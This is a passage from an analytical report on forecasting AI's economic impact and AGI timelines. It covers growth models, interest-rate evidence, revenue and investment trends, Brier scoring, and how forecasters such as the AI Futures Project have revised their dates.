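For each indicator, the lab simulates how much the figures could vary by chance if the underlying level had not changed since 2010. It calls the evidence strong if the real figure is above 95% of the simulations, and mild if it is above 80%. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones among twelve independent indicators. The actual counts of two strong and four mild are higher, although related indicators tend to move together. Both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets,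 reflect old upward trends that have continued. Because the comparison is with 2010, a trend can earn a strong rating without speeding up.

Official statistics may also miss some of AI's effect. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach two points by 2028. That would be a serious error in a country that grows by 2 or 3% a year, but growth of 20% would still show up clearly in the statistics.

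### Why some models predict growth of 20 or 30%

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak. They argue that AI could cause such growth because companies can use their profits to build more AI workers, whereas the human workforce grows slowly however much companies earn.

Part of their case rests on a simple equation,

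*Y* = *A* · *K*^β,

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is capital, which here includes AI workers. Research raises *A*, but with diminishing returns. On the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If β = 1, doubling both capital and research therefore raises output by 2^1.32, or 2.5 times. The extra output pays for more capital and research, and each round of investment produces a bigger gain than the last. Growth keeps speeding up as long as β is above 0.68.

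Their second argument does not need any progress in technology. If AI workers can replace people, the economy can grow by more than 30% a year when

*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *c* is the cost of the hardware for one AI worker and *s* is the share of output that people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a best guess of how much calculation a human brain does. People would then have to invest only 20% of output, which is normal for a rich country.

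This result is sensitive to the guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much calculation, *c* would be $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. But Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that trend continued, a tenfold error would delay the result by about a year, so the cost of AI matters much less than whether it can do the work at all.

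Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but think that using it to prevent such growth would require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to go ahead.

*GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed model from Epoch AI, with three linked parts. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which increase AI's effective computing power. That computing power determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them. Automation then raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

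In the model used in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do about 50 to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then added cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

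The model also produces results that its makers do not believe. By default it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which they see as some evidence that the world invests too little. The model is more likely at fault, because it assumes that AI without a body can do every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that many tasks would also need robots. The model is still useful for comparing assumptions, but not for predicting when a takeoff will happen.

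### What happens when people still do some of the tasks

Many economists expect far less growth. Daron Acemoglu, for example, thinks AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year. The main objection to models of explosive growth is that the tasks people still do will limit overall growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that live music keeps getting relatively more expensive because manufacturing becomes more productive and live music does not.

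Consider an economy with two equally important tasks. AI can do task A, such as analysing data, while only people can do task B, such as caring for patients. Output is

*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *A* and *B* are the amounts of each task, both 1 before AI arrives, and ρ measures how well more of one can make up for less of the other. The table shows output when AI greatly increases *A* and *B* stays the same.

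| How well A can replace B | ρ | Output if AI does 100 times as much A | Output if AI does 10,000 times as much A | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (the default in Epoch AI's model) | −0.65 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Moderately | 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Easily | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

If ρ is below zero, even unlimited data analysis can raise output only to a fixed ceiling. Once AI does 100 times as much of task A, further improvement barely raises output. Nordhaus makes the same point about information and handicrafts.

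The ceiling can still be high. If everyone who used to do task A moves to task B, twice as many people do B, and the ceiling in the second row doubles to 5.8. The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more kinds of task. In an economy with many equally important tasks that cannot replace each other at all, output can rise tenfold if AI automates 90% of the tasks and people move to the remaining 10%, or a hundredfold if it automates 99%.

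Whether growth is explosive then depends on how fast output approaches the ceiling. A 5.8-fold rise over five years is growth of 42% a year, but over fifty years it is only 3.6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could cause a surge in output, even if only a temporary one. The Baumol effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth would accelerate forever, but a weaker reason to doubt a few years of extraordinary growth. The main uncertainty is how quickly AI and robots could take over physical and personal work, and the models mostly assume this speed.

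*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another way around the bottleneck. In its model, people generate data as they work, and the data help automate more tasks. More data or more machines alone would produce only limited growth, but together they can make output grow without limit in a finite time, even if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the last. As with the software models of AI research, the infinite result is not a literal forecast.

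### What interest rates imply about expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that bond markets already contain a forecast of transformative AI. People save to have money when they need it more. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to die by then has even less. If many people held either belief, lenders would demand higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) well before AI transformed the economy.

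A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* ≈ *d* + γ*g* + *m*,

where *d* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *m* is the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With *d* at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no catastrophe, the rate is about 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be about 31%.

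Nobody is certain, and partial belief has a much smaller effect than certainty would. With the same values of *d* and γ, if people see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years and stay there, the yield on a ten-year bond rises by about 0.7 percentage points. If they see a 50% chance, it rises by about 4.4 points. A 10% chance that everyone dies within the decade adds about 1.1 points, because money saved for that outcome would be worthless.

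Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described US ten-year real rates as elevated, but not clearly outside their historical range. It rated them mild evidence of a transformation, up from neutral in an earlier version. Investors as a group therefore probably put the chance of explosive growth within a few years below 50%. Interest rates do not rule out that they put it at 10%, because government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily move rates by as much as 0.7 percentage points.

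A more direct test is whether interest rates move when AI improves. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory, this means investors either came to expect less growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

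The fall counts against the idea that each release convinced investors a takeoff was closer, but it has other possible explanations. A good model can disappoint investors who expected a better one. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy as a whole to grow quickly. And with only a few releases in two years, unrelated news could have caused the fall.

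Markets may also be wrong, so low interest rates are better evidence of what investors believe than of what AI will do. Investors took weeks to react to the spread of COVID in early 2020, although the information was public. Anyone who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before other investors agree, and nobody could collect on it if AI killed everyone. Expert forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, and bond traders have no obvious advantage over them.

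### Revenue and investment

Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers pay for what AI can do now. Revenue figures also come out quickly, since companies often report them several times a year. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, alongside coding uplift and METR's time horizon.

The group found that the leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved the Automated Coder, extends the relationship to get the matching index score, and uses its model of AI progress to estimate when the index will reach that score. Linking revenue to capability rather than to dates lets the forecast change if chip supplies run short or AI speeds up research.

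The guess about revenue is the weak point, because no particular amount of money corresponds to automated coding. A company's revenue also depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. For these reasons, the group gives more weight to coding uplift.

Revenue growth also has a limit. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion that kept growing at that rate would reach $50 trillion after three years, about what Potlogea and Ho estimate all the world's workers earn in a year. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow, and its central estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, the same thousandfold rise would take about four years. Either the growth ends soon or AI companies come to receive a large part of the world's income, and the second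 outcome would be very strong evidence of a transformation.

A slowdown in revenue would be harder to interpret. A company that believed a takeoff had begun might move chips from serving customers to its own research, or keep its best model for internal use. Its sales could then stall while its research sped up. Forecasters should therefore look at revenue together with how companies divide their computing power between customers and research, though few companies publish that split.

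Investment shows what companies expect to earn later. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. In 2022, the five biggest builders of AI infrastructure spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match their spending, and use that spending to estimate how large a productivity boom the companies must expect.

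Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as one of the more informative inputs to a forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors have been wrong together before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed for years, and many went bankrupt, even though the internet did transform business. A company may also build data centres mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival that builds them.

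Investment can also raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive. An extra $380 billion of investment in one year is more than 1% of US output, although some of it pays for imported equipment and some goes to data centres abroad. A modest rise in growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that the finished data centres are doing useful work.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will change the economy slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed almost everything. They expect AI to have similarly large effects over decades and to remain a tool under human control.

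"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that people often treat as one. First, researchers develop a method that gives AI a new ability. Companies then turn the ability into reliable products. People and businesses adopt the products. Finally, organisations change their jobs, rules and ways of working to take full advantage of them. Each step has its own speed, so quick progress in the first does not guarantee quick progress in the others.

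Turning an AI into a product takes time because a system that usually succeeds may still fail too often for the job. Self-driving cars could handle most roads many years before companies trusted them without a driver, and developers had to learn about rare dangers from real driving. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, since hospitals and regulators want evidence before they rely on a new system. Reorganising work around a new technology can take longest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a big steam engine with a big electric motor, and made large gains only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

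The figures on AI use at work partly support this view. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that about 36% of people used generative AI at the end of 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. By mid-2025, workers used it in 5.7% of working hours, mostly for separate tasks such as drafting text. But that share had risen from 4.1% in late 2024. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half of all working hours by late 2028, and AI would have spread far faster than electricity did through factories.

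Software is a hard test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers adopted AI early and can deliver their products over the internet. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace with releases.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If coding gets 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases become 1.3 times as frequent when coding was originally about 36% of the work:

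1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The rest might be design, testing, approval and talking to customers. The figure is rough because 180% is the top of the range. Some of the extra code may also have had little value, or gone into tools their developers never meant to release.

The result fits the four steps well, but it does not show that the delays must last for decades. AI agents are starting to test and review software too, and a 30% rise in releases is already large compared with productivity growth of 2% a year. The lack of extra downloads may be harder to overcome, because people have limited time to try new software.

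AI research can still speed up before the wider economy does. At a company such as Anthropic, the people who build a new AI model are also its first users. They do not have to wait for customers, most regulators or a sales team, and they can change how they work within weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by autumn 2026, while productivity in US business was growing at close to its long-run average. Both can be true because the leading AI companies employ a tiny share of all workers.

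*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about institutions. It expects human decisions and official procedures to fall behind if technology advances ten times as fast. The disagreement is over whether slow adoption gives society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, but in a software-only takeoff the most important changes happen before most businesses have adopted the technology.

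If AI research keeps accelerating but adoption follows its usual course, AI companies will report faster progress over the next few years while software releases, working hours and productivity stay close to their present trends. If more capable AI also helps businesses install and use it, the gap between coding and releases should shrink with each new generation of models. Repeating the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang every six months would show which is happening long before national output figures could.

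## Scoring forecasts and revising them

Forecasters who publish probabilities can find out how good they were once events settle the questions. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the forecaster gave the event 10% and it happened, the score is 0.9², or 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

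Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by saying 30%. Saying 10% to sound confident, or 50% to be safe, worsens the expected score to 0.25.

The score for a single forecast depends heavily on luck, and sometimes on the judge. LEAP's median forecast of 10% for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 will score 0.81 or 0.01 depending on how the judge reads the Clay Mathematics Institute's statements.

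Scoring a forecast on one deadline can also penalize a forecaster who was nearly right. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded predictions, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36. But OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only about eight months after the deadline. Scoring several deadlines gives forecasters credit for being close. The table compares two imaginary forecasters' predictions of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by each date, counting the 2026 proof as a solution.

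| Deadline | Solved? | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| End of 2026 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.90 |
| End of 2027 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.57 |

B looked far better at the end of 2025, and A looks far better a year later.

Predictions without probabilities are harder to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots and poor for near certainties, and readers can't tell from the count alone which these were.

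### Why nobody can score an AGI date yet

AGI will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet, and the years without it provide very little information about which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. If the year ends without AGI, their Brier scores will be 0.0025 and 0.0001, a trivial difference, although their median dates may be decades apart.

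The record of past predictions is not encouraging either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach various goals. The experts' predictions looked just like both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. Most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets.

Forecasters therefore have to be scored on milestones nearer than AGI. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI events 6 to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters can build a track record. A US intelligence agency's tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that such records can identify people who forecast much better than others. But skill at precise, short-term questions may not carry over to a vague, long-term one. It is also unclear whether AI researchers, who know the subject, deserve more trust about AGI than superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

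Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This half predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected such machines later, so the year's results gave little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

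People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Only a milestone that measures real work could distinguish their views. Redwood Research predicted milestones of this kind when it assessed Anthropic's date for powerful AI. It expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day.

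### Todd's comparison of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published the broadest recent comparison of AI forecasts with what had happened. It covers forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public, statements by company leaders, and the *AI 2027* scenario. It also includes Todd's own answers to some of LEAP's questions, which Todd gave after joining its panel in August 2025. In March of that year Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

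Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their claims about the next six months to mean the next six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters but often still underestimated it. Of five formal forecasts, the result fell within Todd's range in three, and the other two forecasts were much too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion a year, may instead turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now.

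The table sets some of these forecasts beside those in Epoch AI's survey. All revenue figures are annualised.

| Forecaster | Measure and deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | Cybench, computer security tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
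| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early |
| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

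Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% can later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect it to reach only 12%.

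The comparison has several weaknesses. Todd, who had publicly argued for short timelines, chose the questions and judged the answers, including his own. There were few questions, and several depended on how quickly AI improved at problems with checkable answers, so one surprise could produce several misses. The leaders mostly gave no probabilities, so their record can't be compared with anyone's Brier score.

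Benchmarks may also make forecasts of fast progress look more accurate than they were. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. But Naam calculates that the scenario's figures for the length of task AI can do with 80% success were 111 times what OpenAI found on its employees' real work, and 114 times what Google found. Revenue is the best evidence against this concern, because customers paid for real use and spent more than most forecasters expected. Todd's main finding is therefore convincing for benchmarks and revenue. The ranking of forecasters is less certain, and neither result establishes when AGI will arrive.

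### Scored forecasts from LEAP

Todd could compare so many people because LEAP had asked them the same questions. In its early surveys, 23% of experts expected AI to score close to the maximum on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI scored 94% on the benchmark over four years before that date.

The 23% is a share of experts, so squaring the difference between 23% and 100% would not give a valid Brier score. If the event happens, an expert who gave it a 40% chance would score 0.36 and one who gave it a 1% chance would score 0.98, though both might belong to the other 77%. To score the panel, the institute has to score each expert's probability.

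The panel also underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. The median expert expected AI to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but it had nearly done so by May. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the forecast implied about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That was the average pace since 2019, but METR had already reported a much faster recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found similarly low forecasts among superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours).

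A forecaster can also overreact to an early result. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra called this forecast much too low because of one very uncertain measurement. That judgment was too quick, since METR's November figure, though from new tasks, fell well inside the range of 15 to 40 hours.

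### Later, earlier and much earlier

Unusually, the AI Futures Project has published its forecast dates, its reasons for them and its mistakes. Its members had already revised their forecasts substantially before *AI 2027*. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI at roughly 2070 in 2018 and at 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021.

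| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI in 2028 | TED-AI in 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI at the end of 2029 | TED-AI in 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI around 2030 | TED-AI in 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI in December 2030 | TED-AI in January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Automated Coder earlier by a similar amount |
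| August 2026 | SAR as likely as not before 2029 | Little change |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025 partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. Lifland also corrected errors in the group's model and took account of METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. Several newspapers then compared 2027, which the group had previously considered the most likely year, with a new median or with the output of its new model, which made the delay look longer than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

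The group's November range for the probability of TED-AI before 2028 was 35 to 65%. Anyone near the top of that range now has an earlier median than either man had in April 2025.

The milestones in the table change from row to row, which makes the size of each revision hard to judge. The assumption about slowdowns also changed. Until August 2026, some of the group had assumed that nobody would slow AI down, and others had not thought much about it. Lifland and colleagues then decided that all their dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would get an earlier date from that decision alone.

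### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year rather than the predicted $18 billion. Progress in software repair was far behind schedule, with a best score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.

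The overall grade depended on how the group averaged the results. Averaging the categories gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want one topic to dominate. Progress on the time horizon was on schedule according to one version of their 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error.

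They then used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

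Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate, including coding agents that save hours of work and assistants that few people use. The scenario was clearly wrong about the leading company's head start, which the group had put at three to nine months and later judged to be two months at most. In August the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%, but found that the Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together as the scenario had described for mid-2026.

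A single average pace is a risky basis for predicting a date, because the measures being averaged can progress at different rates. In February, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind. By November, the group estimated that it was about five months ahead.

### When to change the model

Before November, even the group's most aggressive inputs gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group then inferred from METR's report. An event with a 4% chance should still happen about once in 25 forecasts, so one miss does not prove a model wrong. The forecaster also has to check how well another model would have done.

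Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that a model was sound, and a rival model had given the result a 40% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first model is sound falls to

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 29%.

If the rival had given the result only 5%, the probability would fall just to 76%, and there would be little reason to switch.

The result may also be wrong, since nobody observed a 1.7-fold speed-up directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress could come from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In one model, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli has no figures for how much Anthropic added, but points out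 that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to let them run more experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates, which reached 12-fold in an informal poll in October. Under the same model, even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold. However, OpenAI asked them to compare its best AI with GPT-5.2, not with no AI, so their total gain must be larger.

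If the measurement holds up, changing the inputs is enough when the forecaster already thought the new values plausible. The forecaster needs a new model when the new values had seemed implausible, when misses keep going in the same direction, or when the model leaves out something that matters. The group found such an omission in August and added the time companies need to retrain their AI. After November it could not tell whether its inputs or its model's structure had failed. Publishing simpler extrapolations as well was therefore sensible, because readers could use them without trusting the old model.

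Forecasters can also allow for mistakes they have not found yet. In April 2025 the group's main model predicted December 2028 for an AI slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, but Lifland's published median was 2030. In August 2026 Lifland thought the later date had been the better one and again chose later dates than the model's. Three months later, a surprise pointed to earlier dates instead. Unknown errors are therefore a stronger reason to widen a forecast in both directions than to move it later.

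### A routine for revising

Forecasters are less likely to explain away new evidence if they decide beforehand what would change their minds. The first two rows of the table list triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for people who assume long timelines. The other triggers and all the tests are examples of how to make such a list specific.

| Trigger | Test | Forecast to review |
|---|---|---|
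| AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own | 80% success on new tasks that take skilled people at least 120 hours | Automated Coder |
| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Two companies report this for the same list of tasks, and outsiders check it | SAR and the speed of takeoff |
| Progress slows | METR's time horizon takes more than seven months to double for a full year | Automated Coder and SAR, towards later dates |
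| AI speeds up research without more chips | A company's progress stays twice as fast while its computing power for experiments stays level | Chance of a software-only takeoff |

A trigger should start a review rather than automatically set a new date, since its meaning will depend on what else has happened. The review should cover only the forecasts that the evidence concerns. Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI's effect on AI research. Its report is therefore evidence about SAR, but gives little indication of how soon AI would go on to match experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

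Estimates that share an assumption can all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods for dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and each relied on the same forecast of how fast AI would improve. In November that forecast looked too slow, so all three dates looked too late. Anyone who had treated the methods as independent would have been badly overconfident.

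Forecasters who write down their reasons can later find the assumption that failed. In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. One reason was that AI seemed unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because its time horizon would have to double every 96 days. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so that reason is now much weaker. In the later Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt traced another error to a single number. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times.

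A forecaster who can already tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. If someone at 40% expects to be at 60% next month whatever happens, the right forecast today is 60%. If they expect to be at either 60% or 20%, with equal chances, 40% is correct. FutureSearch applied this test to its own forecasts in April 2026 and admitted to having a feeling about which way its next change would go.

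Frequent reviews are also getting cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. How well these systems do on less standard questions, such as those about AGI, is still uncertain.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

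People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast come true or fail. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improved at a steady rate became a plan for the whole industry, because each company expected to fall behind if it didn't keep that pace. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of early AGI could attract money and talent and bring the date forward, while forecasts of late AGI could reduce investment.

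A warning can delay the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, according to the AI Futures Project. If governments take the advice and SAR does not arrive in 2027, that will not prove the forecast wrong, because it assumed no substantial slowdown.

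To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability of a slowdown. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

A 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be scored if a slowdown happens. Alexander lists conditional questions like this among the main open problems in forecasting. The forecaster should at least say in advance what counts as a slowdown, such as a law or signed agreement that halts the largest training runs for six months or more. Otherwise, a forecaster whose date passes without AGI could excuse the miss by calling any delay a slowdown.
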